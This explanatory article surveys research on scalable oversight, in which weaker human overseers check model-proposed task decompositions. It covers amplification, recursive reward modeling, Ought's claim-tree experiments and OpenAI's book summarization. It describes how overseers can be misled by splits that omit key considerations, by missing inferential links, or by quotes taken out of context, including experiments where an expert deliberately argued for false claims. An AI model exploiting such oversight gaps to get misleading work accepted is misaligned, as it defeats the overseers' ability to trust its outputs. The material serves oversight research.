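# Model-proposed task decompositions checked by weaker human overseers

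## Who splits the task, who answers and who checks

In the supervision of AI systems, task decomposition means splitting work that a person cannot judge as a whole into smaller tasks that the person can judge. The resulting set of tasks or questions is called a decomposition, or split, and its answers should settle the larger task.

A weaker overseer is a person who lacks the time, context or expertise to judge a whole task unaided. Some tasks take too long to judge. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, an OpenAI project, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) found that the people they hired to write and rate summaries took over 12 hours to read a full book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as they took for one summarization task from a split-up book. Other tasks are too specialised, and extra time barely helps. A layperson could study a tax opinion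 for a week and still not know whether it is right. The hope is that weaker overseers can check the pieces of such tasks, and that their verdicts on the pieces add up to a sound verdict on the whole.

Researchers count human checking of model-proposed decompositions among the methods of scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. The method is still a research subject, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

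### Decompose, respond, compose

Wu and colleagues describe the general procedure with two operations. *Decompose* requests the answer to a simpler task. *Respond* answers the task in hand, and where it draws on earlier sub-answers they also call it *Compose*. Composition, combining the answers to the parts into an answer to the parent task, can go wrong in ways that answering a simple question cannot, so it makes sense to count three operations. An appendix to their paper gives the whole thing as a short recursive program, which in plain words runs roughly like this:

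```
solve(task, findings):
    if the findings are not yet enough:
        pick one subtask                       <- decompose
        finding = solve(subtask, no findings)
        solve(task, findings + finding)
    otherwise:
        answer the task from the findings      <- respond / compose
```

Their example of a parent task is a research report on climate change interventions. There are no findings at the start, so the first step is to pick a subtask, such as listing the most promising interventions. That is still too big, so the same procedure runs on the list task and picks a smaller question, such as how effective it is to reduce food waste. Someone can answer this directly from the sources, which makes it a leaf, a task that needs no further splitting. The answer goes back to the list task, where the next subquestion is how nations might coordinate to avoid a tragedy of the commons.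 After enough rounds, the findings suffice to compose the list, and the list becomes a finding for the report. The report may then need another subtask, such as estimating what the top three interventions would cost, before anyone can write it.

The program requests one subtask at a time so that a later subtask can depend on an earlier answer. For example, nobody can estimate the cost of the top three interventions before the list exists. The step that picks the next subtask also determines when to stop. If it stops after food waste and coordination, without covering electricity generation, the list will be bad even if every later step runs perfectly.

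A person, a fixed program or a trained model can split the task, answer the parts or check the answers. In OpenAI's book experiment, a fixed algorithm split the text, a model wrote the summaries and people judged them level by level. "Humans supervised the decomposition" can therefore describe quite different experiments, depending on who filled each role.

### Three questions for a checker

Someone who checks a decomposed piece of work might be answering any of these:

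- Is this sub-answer right?
- Would right sub-answers settle the parent task?
- Does the parent answer follow from the sub-answers?

A decomposition is adequate when correct answers to its parts would let a person answer or judge the parent task correctly.

Suppose a landlord wants to know which of two boilers will cost less over ten years. A model splits the question into purchase price and installation cost. Boiler A costs £1,800 to buy and boiler B £2,400, and either costs £600 to install, so the model recommends A, at £2,400 against £3,000. One checker confirms all four prices with the supplier and the installer, and another redoes the sums and finds no mistake. But the split left out fuel, the largest cost. A burns £900 of fuel a year and B burns £700, so over ten years B is cheaper, at £10,000 against £11,400.

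The checks also require different knowledge. Confirming a price takes a phone call and confirming a total takes arithmetic, but noticing that fuel is missing takes some knowledge of boilers, which a weaker overseer may not have. More local checks would not help, because a local check is a judgment of one piece based only on that piece's direct inputs, and fuel is not an input to any piece here.

The error could fairly be blamed on the composition step instead, since a sensible person adding up "the cost over ten years" ought to notice that none of the listed costs recur. With boilers, most people would notice. But whoever composes the answer then needs the knowledge that whoever split the task lacked, and a checker told to verify the sum has no particular reason to look for missing costs.

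*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that the subtasks in a decomposition will still require judgment, and that existing protocols cannot recombine sub-answers that are probabilistic and correlated. Correlation affects how likely the combined conclusion is to be true. Suppose a conclusion requires two sub-answers to be true, and a checker gives each an 80% chance. If the two are independent, the conclusion has a 64% chance. If both rest on the same survey and are either both true or both false, it has an 80% chance. If they tend to be wrong in different cases, the chance could be as low as 60%. Two people who each see only one sub-answer cannot tell which of these cases applies.

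### What the split costs

Supervising the steps of a task requires someone to know the right steps, and sometimes people already do. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of methods that use more computation on each answer, recommends human-written splits for tasks with known processes and clear control flow, where years of experience have established what to do and in what order. But it also notes that a split written in advance cannot adapt to the particular input.

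Other tasks are harder to split into steps than to do. A fluent speaker sees at a glance that two sentences contradict each other, but would struggle to write subquestions that led a non-speaker to the same verdict.

When a model proposes how to split a task, the human checks the split instead of writing it. This saves effort only if checking is easier than writing, and the saving is worthwhile only if the checks are reliable. Some later work addresses the effort of checking directly and compares splits by their assistive value, meaning how quickly and fully people repair a flawed solution when they see it in each form.

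### Amplification and recursive reward modeling

Most of this work descends from iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* as a way to train a model on tasks that no person can demonstrate or judge. A person H receives a question and asks a subquestion, which a copy of the model X answers. After a fixed number of exchanges, H answers the original question, and X learns to predict that answer. X is useless at first, but it learns the simple answers that H can give unaided, which makes it a slightly better assistant in the next round. To reduce H's work, a second model learns to imitate H's subquestions and final answers. People choose the subquestions and combine the answers in this scheme, though Christiano and colleagues remark that a sophisticated enough X might also help by choosing the subquestions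 itself.

Christiano and colleagues claim that decomposing a task is strictly easier than solving it without help from the model, X. Their experiments bear on this only partly. They trained models on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-vertex directed graph, and used a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human, H. The models needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to that algorithm, depending on the problem, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of worked examples. So once somebody has a good way to split a task, a model can learn to imitate it from relatively few examples. Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that the experiments don't show whether people can find good splits for messy real tasks.

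Amplification also doesn't require a split to be adequate. The sub-answers only have to help a little, because a small improvement over X alone is enough to train a better X. Someone who must decide now whether to trust one answer can't rely on later rounds to improve it. The worked example in the paper's appendix compares two designs for a public transit system. It divides the question into usefulness, cost and possible risks, then divides usefulness and cost into service for particular groups of riders, delays, maintenance, disruption during construction and other items, and ends with an ellipsis. An unfinished list is good enough for training, but someone using it to judge the designs could miss a cost that matters, such as fuel.

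The non-profit Ought tested a closely related hypothesis, called factored cognition, that many workers who each see only a small part of a problem can together do hard thinking. People filled every role in its experiments, which included having some people write trees of claims and others judge them one step at a time.

Recursive reward modeling splits up the work of judging a model's output. A reward model is trained on human comparisons to predict which output people would prefer, and its predictions are used to train another model. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed using models trained this way on narrow tasks to help people evaluate the next, more capable model. Their example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Few people would want to read every draft, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar, trace character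 development and assess the flow of the prose, and a person uses these reports to judge the novel.

Leike and colleagues say a split of this kind must be exhaustive, because if the evaluation neglects some aspect of the outcome, training may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. This is worse than the landlord's honest oversight, because a seller who learns that buyers never ask about fuel has no reason to stock efficient boilers. In 2018 they suggested, without an experiment to support it, that one model propose the split of the evaluation and another criticize it by naming what it omits.

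The whole programme rests on an openly stated assumption that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. This is illustrated with an analogy from complexity theory. Finding a round trip that visits every vertex of a graph exactly once can take exponential time with known algorithms, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Someone proposes an $x$, and the checker tests whether $\varphi(x)$ holds. A proposed split fits this analogy rather badly, because calling it adequate means claiming that, for every consideration $y$, either the split covers $y$ or $y$ does not matter. That claim has the form $\forall y.\,\varphi(x,y)$. The checker cannot establish it just by reading the split, however carefully, and also needs $y$s to test it against. The critic model's job is to supply them, so the check is about as good as the critic's best objection.

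*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gives some idea of what can happen when nobody is responsible for rejecting a bad split. GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks, answered each one and stated its confidence. People saw the full split, answered the subtasks where confidence fell below 0.8 and could override the other answers. GPT-5-mini then composed the final answer. On questions that divide into independent pieces, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for reading comprehension, 18 for very hard exam questions and 10 for factual search. There was no gain on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model's subtasks covered what a conversation was about but missed whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone. If so, people were answering parts of an inadequate split,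 and the procedure gave them no way to send it back. The experiment used only the questions on which the model was least confident, about thirty or fewer from each of these sets, so the contrast between kinds of task deserves more weight than the size of any one gain.

### How experiments make an overseer weaker

Testing this kind of oversight requires people who cannot judge the task unaided and some way of knowing the right answer. Bowman and colleagues worked out a design called sandwiching that supplies both. The experimenter picks a task that specialists can do and unaided participants cannot, with the model's ability somewhere in between. The participants use the model however the method under test allows, without help from the specialists, who only score the result at the end. *Confirmation bias* (2025) credits the idea to Cotra (2021), with Irving and Askell (2019) as a forerunner.

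In the first trial, participants lacked knowledge for MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and time for QuALITY, which asks about stories of some 5,000 words. They had five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. They could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model before answering.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
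| Participants with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Specialists (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants were not told how to split the task, but they improvised some ways to do it. On MMLU, they found it useful to ask about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation between questions, and to collect facts and definitions before asking for a verdict.

The trial relaxed the design by leaving out specialists, so the specialists' scores in the last row of the table come from earlier publications, and the one for MMLU is a conjecture about how a committee of experts would do. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which doesn't happen in real oversight. Bowman and colleagues dropped two of their ten participants, who had scored 84% and 89% unaided. The exclusion fits the design, since somebody who beats the model is not a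 weaker overseer, but it leaves four people per task and hides cases where help makes no difference. Participants were still overconfident with help. When their pooled vote on MMLU reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, combined sandwiching with a task split proposed by a model. The model turns a vague request for a website into a tree of design decisions. At each leaf it asks a non-expert to make simple choices, allowing replies such as "don't know" and "don't care", and it revises the tree as it goes. The score is the share of a hidden list of requirements that the final specification meets. It rose from 0.36 under free conversation to 0.55 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 0.57 to 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The users were simulated by a language model that could see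 the hidden requirements, so these figures are weak evidence of how people would cope. The top level of the tree also seems to have matched the five modules of the target documents, which would have given the model part of an adequate split in advance.

| Experiment | Who split | Who answered | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Hand-coded algorithm | Model | No person; scored against known answers |
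| Ought's claim trees | People | People | Other people, one step at a time |
| Wu and colleagues | Fixed algorithm | Model | Hired labelers, each summary against its direct input |
| Bowman and colleagues | Participants, informally | Model | The same participants |
| Zhou and colleagues | Model | Mostly simulated users | Mostly a model, against hidden requirements |
| Xu and colleagues | Model | Model, with people on low-confidence parts | The same people, who could override other parts |

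## Ought's experiments with people judging one step at a time

In Ought's experiments, people split the tasks, answered the parts and checked the answers. Evans (2020), in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, stresses that the experiments involved no machine learning. This makes them useful for studying human checks, because when a model proposes a split and the final verdict is wrong, it is often hard to tell whether the model split the task badly, answered a part badly or misled the checker. In Ought's main experiment on checking, somebody who had read the whole source wrote the split, so the experiment mainly tested whether people who had read almost none of the source could judge the pieces.

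### Mosaic and the relays

Ought's earlier experiments, in late 2018, were broader tests in which groups of people used two web apps, Mosaic and Relay, to solve whole problems in small pieces.

Mosaic arranged the work as a tree of workspaces, each with one question and a time budget, usually 90 seconds. A participant could answer the question or write subquestions for other people, passing on some of the remaining time. A scheduler assigned the workspaces and held back each question until its subquestions had answers. Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Nearly all the sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test.

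The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when split into pieces, but a session lasted only one hour. Ought was confident that the same people could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice, and said factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also concluded that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and that limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters, would be better. The later experiments, which were about checking, limited characters instead of time.

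Relay participants worked in sequence rather than in a tree. Each spent ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, and then handed a shared document and some code to the next person. The website confirmed final answers. Across 281 attempts, the 98 participants worked on 40 problems and solved 4.

The low success rate, four out of forty, may partly reflect limited time. The attempts took about 47 hours in total, or 70 minutes per problem, and the organisers thought that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. Many of the puzzles therefore got no more time than one person would have needed, and the relay players spent much of theirs catching up. Ought also noted that some players could not have solved the puzzles under any conditions, which made it harder to tell whether splitting the work had caused the failures. Ben Goldhaber,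 who ran the relays, later said that little could be concluded from them about the larger question.

In one relay, 41 players worked in turn on the same puzzle, and a one-line bug stayed in the code until the end because ten minutes was not long enough to find it in a program of that size. This illustrates a problem with checking, since a player who inherits code from strangers must either trust it or spend the whole turn checking it and add nothing. Writing tests for the subproblems was one strategy that seemed to help, presumably because a test lets the next player check a piece of code without reading it.

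### Wentworth's criticism and the replies

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth cited the relays in a criticism of problem factorization, another name for task decomposition. He had expected them to fail, mainly because of what he had seen of ordinary companies. Companies would gain a great deal if they could split hard thinking into small self-contained jobs, but in his experience they are bad at it. For example, he said, a business owner who knows what a deal is for and a lawyer who knows the law usually write a worse contract together than a business owner who is also an expert in contracts. A participant in the relays had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless, that people kept repeating work, and that eventually one person would ignore the notes and solve the puzzle alone. Wentworth called his criticism a one-sided statement of his intuitions and said his considered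 view was less harsh.

The participant's story does not fit every relay, since on at least one puzzle successive players built quickly on each other's work and reached the right answer. The contract example is harder to dismiss because it has the same structure as sandwiching, and the participants in Bowman and colleagues' trial performed below the estimates for specialists, roughly as Wentworth would have predicted.

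Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that he had also expected the relays to go badly. Before anyone played, he had predicted that a relay would need over 250 hours to solve one of the harder puzzles, more than 50 times as long as he would need himself. In another discussion he said he did not expect a small number of people to solve the hardest exercises in a textbook this way, at least without additional tricks, and he doubted that Ought expected it either. The proposals for AI involve much larger trees. If each worker can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate a tree of about $2^{100}$ workers. The workers are also all copies of one model, so a good way of dividing the labour has to be worked out only once. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on these questions, added that economists attribute most of the waste in large organisations to conflicting interests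 among their members, which copies of one model need not have.

Wentworth accepted the point about working out the division of labour once, but said that it should then be central to the proposals and that people should be testing it on humans now. The other points did not persuade him. He said that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, so the claim that enormous ones would get better needs an argument. He had also worked at startups of about twenty people that had plenty of coordination problems, even though everyone broadly wanted the same thing.

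Shah's reply defends the hypothesis against the relay results, but if small groups should fail at hard problems whether or not the hypothesis is true, experiments with small groups can barely test it. Success on easy problems would not be strong evidence for it either. The disagreement is mainly about doing the work in pieces. Someone could agree with Wentworth about that and still think that other people can check an argument in pieces once an expert who understands the whole has written it.

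### From doing the task to judging the answer

Ought had already turned to this narrower question in March 2019. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) calls the new approach factored evaluation, in which different people judge separate steps of an argument and the experimenters combine their verdicts.

Ought moved to factored evaluation for several reasons. If experts or trained models can already produce good answers, there is little point in rebuilding those answers from pieces. Judging a solution is also often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Doing an interesting task in pieces required enormous trees of subquestions, and the obvious shortcut was already close to factored evaluation: experts would answer most of the subquestions, and an adversary would choose which ones to expand. Finally, a judgment that one answer is better than another can serve as a reward in training, whereas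 a demonstration shows a model one good way to behave.

The first version was a game in which a judge had to answer a question, such as what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, far less than the review. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible wrong answer. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and nobody could misquote the review. Each question produced a new pair of answers, which went to a new judge under the same rules. This continued until a judge chose an answer without asking anything.

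By October 2019, Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. One tree ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments to 22 people, without reaching a verdict. Participants found some good tactics, but many depended on the particular rules of the game. Ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a question, could let the malicious expert win, so the team began giving the same subtask to several people and combining their votes. Ought decided to design strategies itself and test them on very small trees first.

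### How the claim-tree experiment worked

Ought published the resulting experiment in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. It used 51 of Roger Ebert's film reviews. For each review, an expert (someone who had read the whole review) wrote a root claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert was either at least 90% sure the claim was true or at least 90% sure it was false. The same expert then wrote a claim tree supporting the root claim, even when it was false. A different expert picked rebuttal quotes to undermine each step.

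The full tree had this shape:

```
root claim
    subclaim 1   <- supporting quotes, rebuttal quotes
    subclaim 2   <- supporting quotes, rebuttal quotes
    subclaim 3   <- supporting quotes, rebuttal quotes
(the step from the subclaims to the root claim has its own rebuttal quotes)
```

Ought calls this a depth-2 tree. A depth-1 tree has no subclaims, and the quotes support the root claim directly. A depth-0 tree has only the root claim. Every review had all three versions.

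Judges had not read the review, and the experimenters showed them one step at a time. Some saw a subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals and estimated how likely it was to be true given those quotes. Others saw the root claim with its subclaims and rebuttals and estimated how likely it was to be true if all the subclaims were. This second judgment tested whether true subclaims would establish the root claim, so the experiment checked the decomposition as well as the subclaims. No judge was supposed to see the whole tree. This is the main difference from debate, a related proposal in which a judge usually sees the whole exchange between two opposing AI systems before choosing a winner.

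Under a weakest-link rule, the root claim counted as true if the judges considered every step likely to be valid, and false otherwise. Each extra step was therefore another chance to reject a good argument.

At least four people judged each step, so the experimenters needed a way to turn several probabilities into a pass or a fail. They chose a percentile and a threshold. Suppose four judges give 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the chosen percentile is the 25th. With $n$ judgments in ascending order, the 25th percentile lies $0.25(n-1)$ places above the lowest one, which is 0.75 of a place when $n=4$. Interpolating between the two lowest judgments gives

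$$10 + 0.75 \times (20 - 10) = 17.5.$$

If the threshold is 50%, the step fails, and the root claim counts as false however good the other steps are. If the judges had said 45%, 60%, 70% and 90%, the same calculation would have given 56.25% and the step would have passed. A low percentile gives most of the weight to the most sceptical judges.

The procedure can accept a false claim (a false positive) or reject a true one (a false negative). Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, recall is the share of true claims that are accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Ought cared most about precision, since an overseer who accepts a false claim may act on it.

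### Results by depth

Ought collected 2,722 judgments, 1,552 of them on steps of the depth-2 trees. It then looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall at each depth while keeping precision above 80%.

| Depth | Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
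| 1 | 30th, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The results for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, although the text limits the analysis to the 49 trees with at least four judgments on every step. Two extra trees would not change the results much, but the three rows do not cover quite the same claims.

Depth 0 tested whether people could guess the answers without any evidence, and they could not. Their median probability was 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. The accuracy of 0.55 in the table comes from accepting two claims and rejecting the rest. Rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51.

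The quotes and subclaims did help, but the precision of 0.91 at depth 2 comes from only 11 accepted claims, 10 of which were true. A standard 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 11 runs from about 59% to nearly 100%, and it doesn't account for the settings having been chosen to fit these same trees. The procedure also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, so an overseer using it would get a fairly trustworthy yes on a minority of good arguments and no help with the rest.

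Depth-2 trees did not clearly improve on depth-1 trees. They led to one more correct acceptance and one fewer wrong acceptance, and Ought says its results do not show whether the two depths differ significantly. A depth-1 tree is just a claim with some quotes, which is the usual way to support a claim about a text. The factored cognition hypothesis needs the second level to let people judge claims that they could not judge from the quotes alone, and the experiment does not show that it did.

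### How much depended on the settings

The best setting for depth 2 used the 1st percentile, which is almost exactly the lowest judgment when each step has so few judges. Each depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments in total, and a single judgment much below 23% on any step could cause the whole tree to be rejected.

Other settings gave quite different results on the same depth-2 trees:

| Percentile and threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
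|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st, 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th, 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th, 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

If four judges rate a step at 25%, 60%, 70% and 90%, the 1st percentile of their ratings is about 26%, the 25th is about 51% and the 50th is 65%. The step passes in the first and third rows and fails in the second and fourth. None of these settings is unreasonable, and someone choosing in advance might well have picked the 25th percentile with a 50% threshold, where four in ten accepted claims were false.

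Ought acknowledges that it chose the settings after seeing the data. It had set a threshold beforehand based on earlier work, but considered the new set-up too different for that threshold to be helpful. Few of the combinations it examined were good. Noisy data would be expected to produce high scores at a few isolated settings even if the method were mediocre, and only a test on a new set of trees could show how much of the 0.91 would hold up.

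Judges disagreed widely about the same step, which was the underlying problem. They also tended to believe claims, and the average judgment was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert had deliberately written a false claim. Using the average judgment would therefore have let through more false claims, which is why low percentiles of the judgments did better. All the judges found some true claims obviously true, but no false claim looked obviously false to all of them.

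Very low scores were informative. At the 25th percentile, 9 trees with false root claims had a step below 25%, compared with 1 tree with a true root claim. Someone who rejected only those ten trees would be right about nine of them, but would accept the other 39, including 16 with false root claims. So when several judges find a step implausible, the argument is probably flawed, but a lack of objections is much less informative.

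### False claims that the judges accepted

To study individual mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted 9 false positives and 12 false negatives among the 49 trees. (The precision it published for this setting, 0.60, fits 8 false positives better than 9, but its list of causes covers nine trees.)

In 8 of the 9 false positives, judges overlooked the absence of key evidence. In 8 of them an individual step was too complex. Seven trees had both problems, and one example shows why the two go together. The root claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. Its four subclaims, slightly shortened, were:

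- The reviewer emphasizes what the film says politically about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasizes its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

None of the subclaims establishes that the political statement pleased the reviewer, who was in fact pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history. The root claim still seems to follow, because the subclaims cover politics, the ban and the reviewer's pleasure. A judge had to notice a missing link between subclaims that were each on the right subject, which is harder than noticing a false subclaim.

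The second expert had read the review and could have seen the mistake, but had no way to explain it. Rebuttals had to be quotations, and a review has no sentence that points out a gap in someone else's argument. Leike and colleagues had suggested having a critic name what a split omits. The critic in the claim-tree experiment could not do this, so the experiment does not show how well judges would do if they were given a proper objection.

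In three of the false positives, the quotes were ambiguous or figurative. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, which were accurate, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and described "a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer meant that the characters were immature adults, which is clear from other remarks in the review, such as that one of them has graduated from college.

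Ought describes such cases with conditional probabilities. Let $S$ be the false claim, $q$ a short quote and $t$ the full review. Then

$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad\text{but}\quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1.$$

A judge who sees only $q$ and believes $S$ has not made a reasoning error. To prevent the mistake, the rebuttal has to supply enough of $t$ to counter $q$, but it was limited to 200 characters. Sometimes a 300-character quote would have been enough, but in other cases the relevant context was spread across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, so no single quote would have worked. Local checks in general have this limitation. Selecting better material to show the judges might fix it, but using better judges would not.

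Poorly chosen rebuttals contributed to two of the false positives. In three, the root claim was not necessarily false at all.

### True claims that the judges rejected

Mistakes by the expert who wrote the tree contributed substantially to 8 of the 12 false negatives. In some trees, the quotes did not support the claim clearly enough. In others, the claim was ambiguous or poorly defined, or a subclaim was more specific than the evidence allowed. An over-specific subclaim is especially harmful under the weakest-link rule, because a judge who rightly doubts one unnecessary detail causes the root claim to be rejected even though it does not depend on that detail.

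Someone who had read the whole source wrote these trees, but the splits were still inadequate. The judges were often right to reject the step they saw, yet the procedure then produced a wrong verdict on the root claim. The experiment rules out a model's weaknesses as an explanation for the wrong verdicts, but it does not rule out weak splits, so it isolates checking less cleanly than it first appears to.

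In 6 of the 12 cases the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, which made it hard to write a convincing small tree. One review described a film about a decent woman called Ruth who puts up with petty cruelties, such as getting stuck in traffic behind a jerk in a pickup truck and having a stranger in a bar give away a plot twist in the book she is reading. The whole paragraph makes it clear that the reviewer likes the film, but no single sentence shows much about the film's quality, so cutting the paragraph into quotes removed most of the evidence. Ought expects larger trees to leave room to argue about such nuances. They might, but someone would still need to read the paragraph to judge a subclaim such as "the tone of this paragraph is affectionate".

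In 5 false negatives, the truth of the root claim was ambiguous. With the 3 doubtful false positives, the answer key was questionable for 8 of the 21 errors. Excluding those 8 trees would raise accuracy at this setting by roughly ten percentage points. That probably overstates the improvement, because Ought examined the errors more closely than the correct verdicts and might have found doubtful root claims among the correct verdicts too.

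### Ought's list of flaws, and what happened next

Ought published an account of the experiment's flaws, several of which could have made the method look better than it is. The experts who wrote the claims were Ought employees who understood the purpose of the experiment. They were told to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees, and the claims needed only small inferences from the text. Experts without training might also be worse at supporting false claims than true ones, which would make the false ones easier to catch. Many judges saw more than one step of the same tree, so not all of their judgments were strictly local. The organisers tried to prevent this through scheduling, asked judges whether they had seen other steps, and discarded the judgments of those who had.

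The comparison between depths was also flawed because judges at depth 2 could see more text. A judge of a root claim at depth 2 could see up to 400 characters of subclaims, while a judge at depth 1 saw 200 characters of quotes. Each also saw 200 characters of rebuttal. Some of the extra text was uninformative standard wording, but if depth 2 had clearly won, the longer text might still have been part of the reason.

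The number of judgments per step also varied. When the verdict depends on the lowest judgment, a step with ten judges is more likely to fail than the same step with four, because a larger group is more likely to include a sceptic. The instructions to judges also changed slightly during the experiment, though Ought did not think this meaningfully affected the results.

Most of the proposed remedies follow directly from the problems:

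- Choose root claims independently of the people who write the trees, and have several people confirm that they are clearly true or false.
- Let a rebuttal be a claim with its own quotes and its own rebuttal, so that the critic can say what is missing.
- Make individual steps simpler, even if this means larger trees, and give judges more practice and feedback.
- Fix the settings and the number of judgments in advance.
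- Give judges the same amount of text at every depth, and recruit enough of them that nobody sees two steps of one tree.
- Start with an easier subject, such as arguments about arithmetic, where judges should disagree less.

Letting critics state objections looks the most promising of these remedies, since it addresses the most common cause of false positives. Simplifying the steps is less certain to help because it lengthens the argument, and under the weakest-link rule a longer argument gives a lone sceptic more chances to reject a true claim. Ought had not tried any of the remedies and said it could not be confident that they would work.

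It does not seem to have tried them afterwards either. Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters and later a research assistant that splits questions for language models. In Ought's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in August 2022, the team recalled that choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, they could not tell whether a simpler task would have worked or whether the method was at fault. They said the findings "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task".

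Someone at the same session asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition. Ought was not sure of any work outside Elicit, but named Sam Bowman, Alex Gray and Jonathan Uesato as researchers interested in it. Bowman's sandwiching trial, published later that year, used free conversation with a model, without claim trees or separate judges for each step. Years after Evans's post appeared, Wei Dai commented under it that the results were not very conclusive and asked whether they were Ought's last word on the subject. No one appears to have published a rerun of the claim-tree design, with either the same rules or the proposed remedies.

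## OpenAI's book summaries, checked level by level

In OpenAI's book experiment, a fixed algorithm split the text and a model wrote only the summaries. Hired labelers who had not read the books judged samples of those summaries, one task at a time. The experiment was much larger than Ought's, with up to about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons from the labelers. But it tested less of the general procedure, because neither a person nor a model had to work out which subtasks would help. Wu and colleagues left that question open, citing Ought's claim-tree experiment when they said that nobody yet knows how far natural tasks can be decomposed.

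The results date from 2021 and come from versions of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 English words. Many later models can read a whole novel at once, so some of the failures below come from splitting books in ways a model would no longer need, though people still read no faster than they did in 2021.

### One book through the tree

If a text is short enough, the model summarizes it directly. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts it into pieces of similar length, requests a summary of each piece, joins the summaries and requests a summary of the result. It tries to cut at chapter breaks and blank lines, though it doesn't always succeed, and it doesn't consider the plot.

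An average book produces a tree like this:

| Height | What the model summarizes | Tasks per book | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaves) | About 600 tokens of the book | About 200 | 128 tokens |
| 1 | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | About 20 | 192 tokens |
| 2 | Up to 8 height-1 summaries | About 3 | 384 tokens |
| 3 | The height-2 summaries | 1 | 384 tokens |

The number of height-2 tasks is an estimate based on the other rows. The final summary is usually at height 3, and rarely at height 4 or above.

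*Romeo and Juliet* is short enough that the model reaches a final summary at height 2. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the word counts from OpenAI's public demonstration. The model condensed the play's 25,433 words into 72 leaf summaries totaling 5,809 words, then into 7 summaries totaling 692 words, and then into a final summary of 116 words. The final summary has about one word for every 220 in the play, and a detail must be kept in all three rounds of summarizing to appear in it.

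A passage from the middle of a novel often makes little sense alone, so the program also supplies as many earlier summaries from the same level of the tree as fit. A leaf passage and its summary take up about 730 of the 2,048 tokens, which leaves room for ten earlier summaries at full length, covering about the preceding 6,000 tokens, or a twentieth of the book. At height 1, the leaf summaries being summarized can fill most of the space and leave room for only one to three earlier ones. Summaries are often shorter than the limit, so somewhat more would fit in practice, but a leaf late in the book still comes with no summary of the book's beginning.

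The exact position of the cuts also affected the summaries. When Wu and colleagues moved the boundaries by changing a random seed, the summaries varied significantly, even with the randomness in the model's own writing turned off. But none of the labelers had the job of judging the split.

### Training on one summary at a time

The training loop had four steps, which Wu and colleagues repeated many times:

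1. The program cuts up a book, and the best model so far writes the lower summaries.
2. The program picks one summarization task from the tree.
3. A labeler either writes a summary for that task (a demonstration) or reads two summaries by the model and chooses the better one (a comparison).
4. The researchers train the model on the result.

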